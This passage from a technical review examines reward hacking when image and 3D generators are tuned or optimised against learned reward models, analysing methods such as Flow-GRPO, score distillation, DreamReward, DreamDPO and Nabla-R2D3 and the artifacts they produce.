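where v is the predicted velocity, dw is fresh random noise and σ_t sets its strength. The additional term in the brackets compensates for the noise, so that in the limit of small steps the sampler still produces the same distribution of images. According to the survey by Liu and colleagues, Flow-GRPO raised accuracy on GenEval from 63 to 95 per cent, and more than 200 papers followed.

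### Near-ties at full strength

The division by the standard deviation has a side effect. Take two groups of four images each:

| Scores | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2801, 0.2802, 0.2803, 0.2806 | 0.2803 | 0.00019 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |
| 0.20, 0.24, 0.28, 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.075 | −1.07, −0.53, 0, 1.60 |

The gaps in the second group are 400 times as wide, yet the advantages are identical. The best image in the first group leads by a margin that no person would notice, and training reinforces it exactly as strongly as the clear winner in the second. (Many programs add a small constant to the denominator, which weakens the effect once the standard deviation gets down to a similar size.)

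Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) call this an illusory advantage in *Pref-GRPO* and blame it for reward hacking. They trained FLUX.1-dev, a flow model, with Flow-GRPO on 5,000 prompts, generating eight images per prompt. With HPSv2 as the reward, the score kept rising while image quality collapsed at around step 160, when the images became severely oversaturated. With UnifiedReward, the images drifted more slowly towards an unnaturally dark style.

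Their derivation pulls the standard deviation σ out of the gradient, leaving a factor of 1/σ in front, and they conclude that tightly clustered scores produce large updates. But the formula still contains each score's distance from the mean, which shrinks in proportion to σ, so the two effects cancel. In any group with unequal scores, the squares of the advantages average exactly 1, as the table illustrates. Groups with nearly tied scores therefore get the same push as other groups, when they ought to get a smaller one.

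Even small errors in a reward model can do harm because they are consistent, with the same image always getting the same score. Suppose the images for a prompt are equally good and HPSv2 scores stronger colour very slightly higher. Their advantages then depend on colour alone, and are as large as if the images differed in quality. Over thousands of prompts the effect of this preference adds up, whereas random errors would cancel out.

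It would also explain why the damage comes late. At the start of a run, the images for a prompt differ in ways that people care about, and the reward model ranks many of them correctly. As the generator improves, those differences shrink and the model's bias accounts for more of the remaining differences in score, but the normalisation still scales the training signal back to full size every time. The spread of HPSv3's scores did narrow during the training run described earlier. Wang and colleagues don't measure the share due to bias, so this part is conjecture.

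Wang and colleagues also point out that HPSv2's scores had a narrower spread within groups than UnifiedReward's, and that images from training on HPSv2 collapsed sooner. This is weak evidence, because the two reward models differ in many other ways. Their set-up may also make near-ties more common than usual, since all eight images in a group began from the same noise and differed only through the noise added during generation.

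A control experiment by Wang and colleagues gives better evidence. They kept UnifiedReward but replaced each image's score with its win rate, the share of the other images in the group that it beat. The order within each group stayed the same, but the dark drift became much weaker. GenEval rose slightly, from 67.28 to 68.13. The UnifiedReward score also rose, from 3.14 to 3.20, so less optimisation of the target can't explain the weaker drift.

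They read this as support for their diagnosis, but win rates are normalised too. If there are no ties, eight images always have win rates of 0, 1/7, 2/7 and so on up to 1, however close the original scores were, so a near-tie still gets full-sized advantages. Win rates do change how outliers are treated. With raw scores, one image far above seven equal ones gets an advantage of 2.65, while with win rates the top image always gets 1.53. An image that scores far above the rest of its group is a likely place to find an error in the reward model, so this cap may be the reason the control run stayed healthier. The experiment shows that the form of the objective matters, but not that near-ties are the cause.

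Averaging over the whole batch reduces the weight of near-ties. If the two groups in the table made up one batch, the advantages in the first would run from −0.001 to 0.009, and in the second from −1.5 to 2.3. But it also mixes easy and hard prompts, so the worst image for an easy prompt can receive a positive advantage because it still scores above the average image for a hard one.

### A brake that grips on one side

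GRPO usually makes several updates from one set of images, so the generator drifts away from the version that drew them. To limit the drift, it tracks the ratio w between a step's probability density under the current weights and its density under the old ones, and maximises

min( w A, clip(w, 1 − h, 1 + h) A )

where clip holds w between the two limits and h is a small number. For an image with a positive advantage, the push ends once w passes 1 + h. For one with a negative advantage, it ends once w falls below 1 − h.

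This brake fails in diffusion and flow models, according to Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *UniGRPO*, because the ratios tend to lie below 1. The reason comes out of the algebra. Let s be the standard deviation of the noise in one step, z the standard normal noise that the sampler actually drew, and d the distance that the step's mean has moved since the update began. Then

log w = (z · d)/s − ‖d‖²/(2s²)

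The first term averages zero. The second is negative after any change to the weights, whatever its direction, so the typical ratio falls below 1.

The ratios then sit closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, so training soon stops pushing away from low-scoring images but can go on reinforcing high-scoring ones well past the point where the upper limit should have stopped it. *UniGRPO* links this to severe reward hacking, since the images not held back by the limit are the ones the reward model scores highest. The shift also varies between denoising steps, so no single value of h can correct it, and the paper recentres the ratios instead.

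According to the survey, another weakness of the standard method is that it gives every denoising step the same advantage. If an image scores well because of its saturated colour, training also reinforces the steps that placed the objects, even though they did not contribute to the score. This wastes effort and probably makes it harder to raise the score by improving the composition than by changing the colour.

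### Searching without changing the weights

Both of these routes change the generator for everyone who uses it afterwards, whereas steering at generation time affects a single image, which the user can inspect and discard.

Noise optimisation keeps the weights fixed and adjusts the starting noise z instead:

z ← z + η ∂r/∂z

The gradient again passes through the sampler, which must run once per update. Abdel Magid and colleagues used this procedure in their study of the people in generated pictures. Direct Noise Optimization (2024) builds a general alignment method on the same principle.

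Fixed weights give some protection, but only while z resembles the ordinary noise that the generator has learned to turn into ordinary images. For a 512-pixel image, Stable Diffusion 1.5 starts from a vector of 16,384 random numbers, whose length (the square root of the sum of the squared numbers) is almost always between 125 and 131. Repeated updates in the same direction can carry z outside that range, where the generator has had no training. Checking the length isn't enough, because a vector in which every number is 1 has a length of exactly 128 but no randomness, and is unlike anything the generator was trained on.

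Best-of-n selection doesn't use the gradient, so it can only return images that the generator would have produced anyway. If n is large, it can still select an image with a rare defect that scores highly, as in the earlier example with 1,000 draws, but an invisible pixel pattern tuned to the reward model will almost never appear by chance.

Best-of-n selection also shifts the generator's output much less than tuning can. The divergence from the original generator is at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is only 1.2 nats for eight images. In Kim and Sim's experiments, tuning with ReFL raised the average HPSv2.1 score of Stable Diffusion 1.5 on one set of prompts from 23.57 to 34.95. Suppose that the untuned generator's scores for a prompt follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of two points, which is probably generous. An image that matched the tuned average, 11.4 points higher,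 would then come up about once in 160 million draws, so best-of-n selection would practically never find one.

### Are policy gradients safer?

The main evidence for policy gradients is a comparison that Zhang and colleagues published in 2024. They tuned Stable Diffusion 2 on ImageReward with their own policy gradient method and four others, using the same 1.5 million prompts for each. Five people judged each pair of images for 400 test prompts. The table gives the average scores on prompts from DiffusionDB and the ranking by human preference.

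| Method | ImageReward (target) | LAION aesthetic score | Human rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 0.170 | 5.783 | not ranked |
| Policy gradient | 0.845 | 5.918 | 1 |
| Reward-weighted training | 0.438 | 5.821 | 2 |
| DRaFT | 0.818 | 5.645 | 3 |
| ReFL | 1.290 | 5.845 | 4 |
| RAFT | 0.338 | 5.881 | 5 |

Reward-weighted training fits the generator to images from the untuned version, weighting high-scoring images more heavily. RAFT repeatedly retrains the generator on its own highest-scoring images, and here it broke down during training.

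ReFL's poor rank is weak evidence about its type of gradient, because ReFL raised the target score much further than the other methods did. Gao and colleagues' curve would predict trouble for any method pushed that far. DRaFT is a better comparison with the policy gradient, because their target scores are almost the same. People ranked DRaFT lower, and its aesthetic score fell below the untuned generator's, so the direct gradient did more damage at a matched score.

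Zhang and colleagues, however, combined the policy gradient with two safeguards. They added the ordinary diffusion training loss to their objective to prevent over-optimisation by pulling the generator back towards real images. They also normalised over the batch, which gives near-ties little weight. Their result supports this combination but doesn't show how much the policy gradient contributed.

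In Wang and colleagues' run, training with Flow-GRPO on HPSv2 severely oversaturated the images and made them match their prompts less closely, with the GenEval score falling from 62.92 to 59.31. Liu and colleagues' survey describes rising scores with falling quality as a late-training problem across this family of methods, and separately reviews papers that try to fix it.

Training with direct gradients does not always lower other scores. In *UniGRPO*'s experiments, ReFL improved GenEval from 0.83 to 0.85 over the same starting generator, even though Liu, Ye and colleagues had used a different reward model as the target. Results also varied widely among the four direct methods that Kim and Sim ran on HPSv2. On the prompts from the HPSv2 benchmark, ReFL gained 11.4 points on the target, and PickScore rose from 20.55 to 21.96. AlignProp, another method that sends the reward's gradient through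 the sampler, gained only 1.4 points, and PickScore fell to 20.21. When the methods differ, a larger gain on the target is evidently not a reliable sign of more damage.

The 2024 claim holds up in a narrower form. Policy gradients avoid errors that can be reached only by following the reward's gradient, such as faint high-frequency patterns, because ordinary sampling almost never produces them. They don't prevent errors in colour, brightness or style, because ordinary samples already vary in these respects and give a policy gradient plenty of examples to reinforce. GRPO's normalisation keeps reinforcing these errors after the useful differences between samples have gone. Switching to GRPO is therefore unlikely to fix oversaturated images.

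Training length also can't be used to compare the risk of reward hacking across methods, because a step changes the generator by a different amount in each. Wang and colleagues' images collapsed near step 160. Zhang and colleagues' policy gradient run levelled off after about 1,000 steps and their DRaFT run after about 4,000, while DiT-Air's reward stage lasted 4,800. A fair comparison would start the methods from the same generator, use the same reward and the same penalty for drifting from that generator, and have people judge the images at equal target scores.

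## Optimising a 3D object against an image reward

Tuning an image generator changes a network that later serves many prompts, whereas most work on rewards in text-to-3D generation optimises one object for one prompt. The object's own parameters are the only large set that changes. A frozen image diffusion model supplies the training signal, and a reward model can add to it. Both networks receive only images of the object, so it can do well on both without having a sensible shape.

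### Score distillation, step by step

The object is a set of numbers θ. In a neural radiance field (NeRF), these are the weights of a small network that returns a colour and a density for any point in space. In Gaussian splatting, they are the positions, sizes and colours of many soft blobs. A renderer g turns θ and a camera position c into a picture x = g(θ, c), which is differentiable in θ.

DreamFusion, which introduced score distillation in 2022, repeats a short loop:

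1. Pick a random camera c and render the picture x.
2. Pick a noise level t, draw noise ε and mix them as x_t = α_t x + σ_t ε.
3. Give x_t and the prompt y to the diffusion model, which returns its noise estimate ε̂.
4. Subtract the noise that went in, and send the difference back through the renderer to θ.

Averaged over cameras, noise levels and noises, the gradient is

E[ w(t) (ε̂(x_t, y) − ε) ∂g/∂θ ]

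where w(t) sets how much each noise level counts.

A single grey pixel shows what the difference does. Suppose the render has the value 0.50, α_t is 0.8, σ_t is 0.6 and the noise is 0.30, which makes the noisy pixel 0.58. If the diffusion model estimates the noise as 0.20, its one-step prediction is (0.58 − 0.12)/0.8, or 0.575. The difference ε̂ − ε is −0.10, and a step against the gradient raises the pixel from 0.50 towards 0.575. In general,

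ε̂ − ε = (α_t/σ_t)(x − x̂_0)

so every step pulls the render towards the one-step prediction x̂_0. That prediction is blurred when the noise is strong, but the camera and the noise change each time, and the object settles over thousands of steps.

Score distillation uses the gradient of the squared error between ε̂ and ε, but leaves out the factor that comes from differentiating through the diffusion network. The result approximates the gradient of a KL divergence from the distribution of noised renders to the diffusion model's distribution of images for the prompt.

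Score distillation has two familiar faults even without a reward. The first is oversaturated and oversmoothed output, which *RewardSDS* (2025) lists among the common problems of plain score distillation. DreamFusion used a guidance scale of 100, whereas 7.5 is typical for sampling images. The second is the Janus problem, in which an animal has a face on more than one side. MVDream, a diffusion model that generates several views of an object together, reduces this problem, and most of the reward methods below start from it. Because both faults occur without a reward, an oversaturated or two-faced object is evidence of reward hacking only if the same run without the reward produces a better one.

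### Adding the reward's gradient

The most direct way to use a reward is to optimise the 3D object to increase it. *Dive3D* (2025) describes how early text-to-3D methods such as DreamFields and CLIP-Mesh did this with CLIP alone, by improving the match between the prompt and the rendered views. HPSv2 could replace CLIP without changing the formula. With either model, the score is the only part of the optimisation that favours natural images.

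Ye, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *DreamReward*, kept score distillation and subtracted a weighted reward from its loss. Their gradient is

E[ w(t) (ε̂ − ε − λ ∂r(x̂_0)/∂x) ∂g/∂θ ]

where λ is the weight of the reward. The extra term says how to change the pixels of the render to raise the score, and the renderer passes that on to the object.

DreamReward trains its own reward model, Reward3D, on about 25,000 comparisons of objects generated with MVDream. The objects came from 2,530 prompts, with four to ten objects per prompt. Annotators rated each object from 1 to 6 on its match to the prompt, its overall quality and its consistency across views. Reward3D starts from ImageReward and takes four views of the object and their camera positions as input. It overfitted quickly, and freezing part of the network helped.

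Reward3D fits the task better than a reward trained on single pictures, but its training data has two gaps. Every object came from one generator. Ye and colleagues also filtered the objects before annotation because many had collapsed, so Reward3D probably learned little about badly broken shapes, which an optimiser may produce.

Ye and colleagues increase the weight of the reward from zero during the run. At the end, they switch off score distillation and take 200 more steps on the reward alone, with a large weight. They report that this improves the object's appearance and makes training more stable. It also removes the only term that kept the renders close to images to which the diffusion model assigns high probability, so these steps again optimise only the reward, though from a much better starting point.

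In one respect, reward hacking is easier with a 3D object than with a tuned image generator. The object's parameters serve a single prompt, so optimisation can add a pattern that raises the score for that prompt alone. But the same patch of surface appears in many views, and many faint adversarial patterns that raise the score from one camera probably fail when the angle or distance changes.

### Using the reward only to choose

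The reward can also pick between noises without supplying a gradient. Adding different noises to the same render gives different one-step predictions, and some look better than others. *RewardSDS* draws N noises at each step, scores the prediction from each and gives the better ones more weight:

E[ w(t) (1/N) Σ_i q_i (ε̂_i − ε_i) ∂g/∂θ ]

Here q_i is the weight that noise i earns from its score. The reward needs no gradient, so any scoring program will do.

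The paper compared several rules for setting the weights, using ImageReward as the reward and a language model to grade the results from 1 to 10. The test used 25 prompts and optimised flat images instead of 3D objects. Choosing a noise at random scored 6.69, keeping only the best noise scored 7.05, and favouring the top two while pushing away from the bottom two scored 7.17. The more elaborate rules also average over several noises, which steadies the updates regardless of the reward. But keeping only the best noise involves no averaging, just like random choice, and it accounts for three quarters of the gain, so most of the benefit seems to come from the selection.

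Optimising against a reward often works, and people noticed the improvement in 3D. For objects made by Gaussian splatting from 30 prompts, their average rating for match to the prompt rose from 2.74 to 4.11 out of 5, and for realism from 2.28 to 3.13. The CLIP score rose only from 24.71 to 25.24, which shows that a small change in one score can accompany a large change in what people see.

Zhou, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *DreamDPO*, draw just two noises. HPSv2 scores the two one-step predictions, and the update pulls towards the winner and pushes away from the loser. With + for the winner and − for the loser, the gradient is

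E[ w(t) ((ε̂₊ − ε₊) − (ε̂₋ − ε₋)) ∂g/∂θ ]

Substituting the identity above for both differences gives (α_t/σ_t)(x̂_0₋ − x̂_0₊), in which the render x has cancelled. Each step moves the object in the direction from the losing prediction to the winning one, whatever its current render, and no remaining term falls to zero once the object looks right.

This makes ties a problem, because two predictions with nearly equal scores can still differ in thousands of pixels, and the direction of the step is then almost random. Zhou and colleagues found that the basic formula failed to give realistic results, and they blamed these near-ties. They added a threshold, so that when the scores differ by less than 0.001, the update keeps only the winner's term. At that gap, HPSv2 would predict a preference of only about 52 per cent for the winner, if its temperature is 0.01 as assumed earlier. In toy experiments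 on flat images, a small threshold gave more detail than a large one, but a threshold of zero gave chaotic updates.

Zhou and colleagues argue that ranking is less demanding for a reward model than scoring, because only the order of the scores has to be right. This holds for errors in scale but not for a consistent bias toward something irrelevant, because a model that scores strongly coloured images slightly too high will also rank them too high.

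Such a preference can have a large effect over many steps. Suppose each noise shifts the object's colour by a small random amount, and the reward always selects the more saturated of two results. The selected shift is on average 0.56 standard deviations above the mean, so after 10,000 steps the object has drifted by about 5,600 standard deviations. Random choice would have left it within a few hundred. In a real run the diffusion model counteracts this drift, but the example shows why the limit on best-of-n selection discussed earlier doesn't carry over to score distillation, which makes thousands of choices in a row rather than one.

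*RewardSDS* shows a mild case of reward hacking. Using the aesthetic score as the reward added bushes around one 3D object and changed the colours of both examples shown in the paper. On 2D images, the same reward raised the aesthetic score from 5.42 to 5.67 but lowered the CLIP score from 27.93 to 27.30, which is consistent with the aesthetic score ignoring the prompt.

The reward can also come from a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about each picture, which Zhou and colleagues used in addition to a preference model. For the prompt "A dancing elephant", they treated an elephant standing on the ground as the losing case, and the optimised elephant lifted a leg. A question like this makes errors easier to predict, since one can guess that a raised leg will count as dancing.

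### Turning the ranking into guidance

Preference Score Distillation (PSD), by Leng and colleagues, also ranks two noisy versions of one render, usually with HPSv2.1. Unlike DreamDPO, it keeps the whole of ordinary score distillation for the winner and adds the comparison as an extra term. Let ε̃ be the noise estimate after classifier-free guidance. The gradient is then

E[ (ε̃₊ − ε₊ + b (ε̃₊ − ε̃₋)) ∂g/∂θ ]

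The last part has the same form as classifier-free guidance, but its two noise estimates use the same prompt and come from the winning and losing pictures. Leng and colleagues derive the term from the KL-penalised objective given earlier, with the noised render as the reference distribution. They replace the ideal tuned diffusion model with the frozen one and drop the terms for the reference distribution, so the derivation is more a motivation for the formula than a proof of it.

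The weight b contains two factors. The first scales the preference term to the same length as the ordinary guidance term. The second is 1/(1 + exp(Δr)), where Δr is the winner's lead. On HPSv2.1's scale from 0 to 1, the second factor is 0.50 for a tie and 0.49 for a large lead of 0.05. If the scores enter the formula on that scale, as the paper's tables suggest, the preference term is always about half as long as the guidance term, even for near-ties, which cause a similar problem in GRPO.

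The other part of PSD concerns the negative prompt. Users of image generators often replace the prompt-free estimate in guidance with an estimate for a list of unwanted features, such as "blurry, deformed", so that guidance moves away from them. The text encoder turns this list into an array of numbers, the negative embedding n. Leng and colleagues start from a hand-written list and then adjust n to raise the reward:

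n ← n + η ∂r(x̂_0)/∂n

This gradient can only change what the diffusion model steers away from. All views share the same n, so the gradient can't place a pattern on a particular patch of the object.

Most of the gain in score seems to come from this step. On 40 difficult prompts, MVDream's objects averaged 0.20 on HPSv2.1, and adding the preference term alone left the average at 0.20. Adjusting the embedding as well raised it to 0.23. So PSD avoids sending the reward's gradient to the object's pixels, but it still depends on the reward's gradient. Quadrupling the learning rate of the embedding raised the target again, to 0.24, while all three held-out rewards fell, and Leng and colleagues describe the result of too high a rate as reward hacking. (The preference term did more in a separate test on flat images, where it raised the held-out ImageReward score from 0.04 to 0.22, the level of ordinary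 sampling.)

The middle column of the table shows what each method substitutes for ε̂ − ε in the score distillation gradient. D stands for ε̂ − ε.

| Method | Term sent to the renderer | Use of the reward |
|---|---|---|
| Score distillation | D | none |
| DreamReward | D − λ ∂r(x̂_0)/∂x | gradient on the pixels |
| RewardSDS | (1/N) Σ q_i D_i | weights for N noises |
| DreamDPO | D₊ − D₋ | ranking of two noises |
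| PSD | D₊ + b (ε̃₊ − ε̃₋) | ranking, and gradient on the negative embedding |

### Scoring pictures that are not the object

All four methods score x̂_0 instead of the render. At α_t = 0.1 the noisy picture is almost entirely noise, so x̂_0 comes mostly from the prompt and the noise rather than the object. A high score at that stage shows that the diffusion model has predicted an attractive image, but the object may look quite different.

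The blur in these guesses also removes fingers, feet and fine texture but leaves colour and overall layout, so colour and layout probably decide most comparisons early in a run. In Leng and colleagues' basic set-up, the render is also only 64 by 64 pixels for the first 5,000 of 10,000 steps, when the rough shape forms, so HPSv2.1's score at this stage can hardly depend on details such as the number of toes on a paw.

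Leng and colleagues suggest that the reward's pixel gradients conflict with the denoising process, because a reward model trained on clean images gives a poor gradient when the noise is strong. They introduce this as a hypothesis, but in the appendix they treat it as established and name it as the source of the floating matter in DreamReward's objects. They don't measure the conflict, and the support for it is indirect: DreamReward, which uses pixel gradients, shows more artifacts than PSD, which doesn't use pixel gradients.

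Other differences between the methods could explain this. Pixel gradients can find adversarial patterns at any noise level, whether or not the two gradients conflict, and DreamReward as published ends with 200 steps on the reward alone. A direct test would record the angle between the two gradients at each noise level, then apply the reward only where the noise is weak. Most of the floating matter should disappear if the hypothesis is right, but it should remain if the reward's gradient is faulty on sharp and blurred pictures alike.

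### A face on every side

A different error would remain even if the reward model scored every picture perfectly. Suppose the prompt asks for a fox, and a reward model scores four views of two objects. The scores are invented.

| View | Correct fox | Fox with a face on every side |
|---|---|---|
| Front | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Left | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Right | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Back | 0.24 | 0.30 |
| Average | 0.275 | 0.30 |

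Each of these scores is reasonable, because people tend to prefer pictures that show an animal's face, and the front of a fox's head makes a better picture of a fox than the back. The mistake comes from averaging scores for separate pictures, since no single picture shows the contradiction between the views.

Using the lowest score across views instead of the average won't help, because the many-faced fox scores at least as high as the correct fox in every view. No rule that rewards higher scores in each view can rank the correct fox above it. The reward model has to take several views as input together. Reward3D does, and Ye and colleagues show an example in which it gives an object with several faces a low score. One selected example is weak evidence of how often it would do so during optimisation, especially as Reward3D's training objects all came from MVDream, which produces extra faces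 less often than other generators.

The second face can form gradually. Two faint dark spots on the back of the head might raise that view's reward from 0.24 to 0.245, and the reward gradient would then strengthen them. The diffusion model may also contribute, because spots that look like eyes make a face the most likely completion of the noisy picture.

Whether this happens depends on how low a probability the diffusion model gives the many-faced fox. Under the formula for the ideal optimum, with a β of 0.005, the fox's higher reward multiplies its relative probability by exp(0.025/0.005), or 148. A model that generates the views together might well give such an object a probability more than 148 times lower than a normal fox's. A model that handles one view at a time is unlikely to, since each view is a good picture of a fox. Consistent with this, Leng and colleagues still found the Janus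 problem when they distilled Stable Diffusion 2.1, which works on single images.

### Colour in place of shape

A rendered image depends on both the object's shape and its colour. A wrinkle in a coat can be a real fold or a dark line painted on a flat surface, and from most angles the two produce nearly the same pixels. The reward is therefore nearly the same, and its gradient doesn't favour the fold. Painting the line is probably easier, because a point's colour affects the image directly, while moving a surface requires raising the density in one place and lowering it in another.

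One partial remedy is to render the object without its colours for some of the steps, lit from one side, so that only the shape can produce light and dark. DreamDPO and the basic set-up of PSD both omit this because of limited memory, so a high HPSv2 score from either could come largely from colour.

In a longer, three-stage pipeline, Leng and colleagues first build the shape and then apply PSD only while they optimise the texture, because the reward models were trained on ordinary colour pictures. The reward therefore can't damage or improve the shape, and any gain in score comes from the texture.

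### Tuning a 3D generator instead

All these methods optimise each object separately, which takes around two hours with DreamDPO. A native 3D generator instead learns from existing 3D objects and produces a new object in seconds. Its developers can tune it on a reward once and then use it for any prompt.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Nabla-R2D3*, do this with ordinary image rewards. The reward for an object z is the average, over random cameras, of the logarithm of the image score R:

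r(z) = E_c[ log R(g(z, c)) ]

The many-faced fox therefore still gets a higher reward. But the generator learned from whole objects, few of which have faces on several sides, so it has to move far from what it learned before it produces such a fox.

The training rule follows from the ideal optimum. If p∗ is proportional to p_ref exp(r/β), then taking logarithms and differentiating with respect to the object gives

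∇ log(p∗/p_ref) = ∇r/β

and the awkward constant Z disappears. Nabla-R2D3 trains the generator to satisfy a version of this equation at every denoising step, with the reward computed on rendered views of the one-step prediction. The generator should then learn a whole distribution of good objects, where a method such as DRaFT simply pushes the reward up.

In practice the reward term is so strong that the distinction may not matter much. For HPSv2, Liu, Liu and colleagues set 1/β to 2 million. Taken at face value, a one per cent higher score then multiplies an object's target probability by about e to the power of 20,000, which is too much for any preference in the original generator to offset. A second penalty on large changes between successive updates slows the drift but doesn't limit its total. The generator's main protection is that training stops early.

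The table shows the results of tuning DiffSplat, a generator of Gaussian splats, on HPSv2. The averages cover 32 objects for each of 60 prompts that the training didn't use. A higher FID here means the rendered views have moved further from what the generator originally learned.

| Method | HPSv2 (× 100) | FID | CLIP match to prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 22.86 | 55 | 34.58 |
| DDPO | 22.23 | 70 | 34.35 |
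| ReFL | 24.92 | 274 | 32.40 |
| Nabla-R2D3 | 27.85 | 131 | 35.35 |
| DRaFT | 32.65 | 225 | 33.99 |

Under HPSv2, DRaFT has the best reward by a wide margin, although the paper credits Nabla-R2D3 with the best. DRaFT's score of 32.65 is suspiciously high. No image generator in the original HPSv2 benchmark averaged much above 28, and it would be odd if renders of quickly generated 3D objects were better pictures than all of theirs. The comparison is rough because the prompts differ. Liu, Liu and colleagues also print a 360-degree view in which an object from the DRaFT-tuned generator has a severe Janus problem, while one from Nabla-R2D3 with the same random seed doesn't.

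Under DRaFT, the CLIP score for prompt match fell by less than two per cent while the FID quadrupled, so anyone tracking only HPSv2 and CLIP would have considered the run a success.

Nabla-R2D3 also damages the generator when the reward is computed without the prompt. Training on the aesthetic score raised that score from 4.72 to 6.44, but the FID rose to 218 and the match to the prompt fell from 34.58 to 25.86. DDPO, the policy gradient method, scored slightly below the untuned generator on the reward it was trained on, whether that was HPSv2, the aesthetic score or a reward based on surface shape, so these experiments can't show whether policy gradients are safer in 3D.

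Liu, Liu and colleagues also compared tuning with score distillation on the same 3D generator, using the aesthetic score. With a reward weight of 1, score distillation reached 5.27 with an FID of 98. The tuned generator reached about the same score, 5.29, after 200 steps, with an FID of 114 and a slightly poorer match to the prompt. Score distillation therefore did slightly better on the automatic measures at equal scores, though the researchers judged its objects worse by eye. Tripling its reward weight raised the score only to 5.38 and doubled the FID to 195. Tuning's clear advantage is speed, at about eight seconds per object compared with five minutes for score distillation.

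Liu, Liu and colleagues report that after long training on either HPSv2 or the aesthetic score, the feet of animals became unnatural. Feet are small in the picture, so a reward model that shrinks its input to 224 pixels has little detail with which to detect the change. The researchers describe the general pattern as a gradual forgetting of natural geometry and meaning.

The third failure came from a reward intended to improve geometry. A network called a normal estimator predicts from a colour picture which way each part of the surface faces. The reward measures how well these predictions agree with the object's true surface directions, which the renderer can compute. But the estimator sometimes predicts relief that isn't there, and the generator then learns to add it to the object. One published example is a juice carton decorated with grapes, where the estimator presumably treated the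 printed fruit as solid. This differs from the failure possible with an appearance reward, where the generator can paint detail onto a surface instead of shaping it.

Liu, Liu and colleagues tried a further reward that needs no estimator. It compares the object's surface directions with those implied by its own depth map, so a printed grape can't distort the score. This reward favours clean, well-defined surfaces, but it doesn't depend on the prompt, so a tidy surface of the wrong shape would score just as well. None of these rewards covers the inside of an object, which no camera view shows.

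More recent work also tunes native generators, often with GRPO and several rewards at once. In *OuroReward*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained on the average of separate rewards for geometry, texture, match to the prompt and overall quality. As training went on, the geometry and texture rewards for the same validation sample more often moved in opposite directions from one training step to the next. This would be expected if colour and shape compete for the same improvement in score, although the rewards are learned models and may disagree for other reasons. *Flow Matching Reinforcement for 3D Mesh Generation via Dynamic Homing Optimization* (2026) argues that most such methods borrow their algorithms from image generation. According to the paper, these algorithms mainly push the generator away from low-scoring results without specifying what it should produce instead, which limits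 how much the geometry can improve.

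## What happens to images as the score rises

As in the 3D experiments, the kind of damage in image generators usually depends on the reward. A reward curve can rise whether the images are getting better or worse, so anyone monitoring a run has to look at the images, and it helps to know which faults a given reward tends to produce.

### Signs and the rewards behind them

Strong colour is the most familiar sign of reward hacking, and it mostly appears when the reward is a preference model such as HPSv2. *Do Less, Achieve More* (2026) describes images with higher contrast and sharper but distorted features, a deviation that grows as training continues. The colour shift depends on the reward. In the Flow-GRPO runs by Wang and colleagues, training with HPSv2 oversaturated the images, while training with UnifiedReward darkened them.

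When a generator gives all its images the same style, the problem is harder to notice because each picture may look good on its own. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes generators tuned on HPSv2.1 that make smooth, glossy and often overexposed pictures whatever the prompt. In one example, a prompt for minimalism produced an oily, heavily rendered image that the reward model scored highly but a person did not. Faces, layout and lighting also become similar across images. The paper's benchmark, DivGenBench, tests for this with 3,200 prompts that each name a specific attribute, so a generator that gives every requested art style the same gloss scores badly even if people like the results.

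They also found that adding the word "realistic" to the prompt of a glossy image lowers its score. An easy check, then, is to score images from before and after tuning, both with and without the word in the prompt. A larger drop for the tuned images would suggest that gloss accounts for part of the score gain.

Excess fine detail is most likely when the reward's gradient passes through the sampler, as in the noisy ReFL and DRaFT images described earlier. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) also reports artificial textures and high-frequency grid patterns. These patterns disappear in thumbnails, so some samples need checking at full size.

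If the reward does not depend on the prompt, the prompt's subject can disappear from the image. *Diffusion Fine-Tuning via Reparameterized Policy Gradient of the Soft Q-Function* (2025) shows images from four successive checkpoints of a DRaFT run (K = 1) trained to maximise the aesthetic score. As the score rises, the images lose the content described in their prompts and turn into abstract textures, and their backgrounds become alike.

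Rewards that check for requested content tend to produce images in which that content is easy to detect. The survey reports gigantic lettering when models are rewarded for legible text, and rewards based on an object detector favour plain scenes built around the requested object.

### Janus-Pro under four rewards

Hong and colleagues compared four rewards on Janus-Pro, a generator that produces an image as a sequence of tokens, much as a language model produces text. They trained it by reinforcement learning for about 3,000 steps on each reward. The rewards were HPS, the object detector Grounding DINO, the two combined, and ORM, a vision-language model fine-tuned to judge whether an image matches its prompt.

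Four of the eight metrics tracked during training mostly measure appearance: HPS, the aesthetic score, PickScore and DeQA, which rates technical image quality. The detector, ORM and VQAScore measure how well an image matches its prompt, and UnifiedReward measures both.

Each run mainly improved the metrics closest to its own reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the aesthetic score but clearly lowered the detector and ORM scores. Training on the detector or ORM raised that reward but lowered HPS, the aesthetic score and DeQA. Training on HPS and the detector together gave steadier, more moderate gains.

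PickScore, VQAScore and UnifiedReward did not rise consistently under any of the four rewards. It is perhaps most worrying that PickScore did not rise when HPS was the reward, because the two models are so similar. If the pictures had become more attractive in general, PickScore should have risen too.

The metrics in the HPS run collapsed soon after step 1,200, and the published curves stop there. It is unclear whether the HPS score collapsed as well. If it did, the run ended in a training breakdown rather than reward hacking, because the score being optimised fell too. The collapse near step 160 in Wang and colleagues' run was different, because HPSv2 kept rising throughout.

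As expected, the images had vivid, oversaturated backgrounds under HPS and simple, object-centred scenes under the detector and ORM. Adding the detector to HPS did not remove the oversaturation. Every reward produced structural defects, including warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs and a human body merged with a bear's head.

Hong and colleagues call these defects a shared blind spot, and the evidence supports that, but it is less clear that training caused them. None of the four rewards meaningfully raised the score from ArtifactReward, the paper's defect detector, but Janus-Pro may have made such defects from the start and training may have failed to remove them. The paper doesn't report defect counts before and after training, which would settle the question.

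### The small model improves and the large one doesn't

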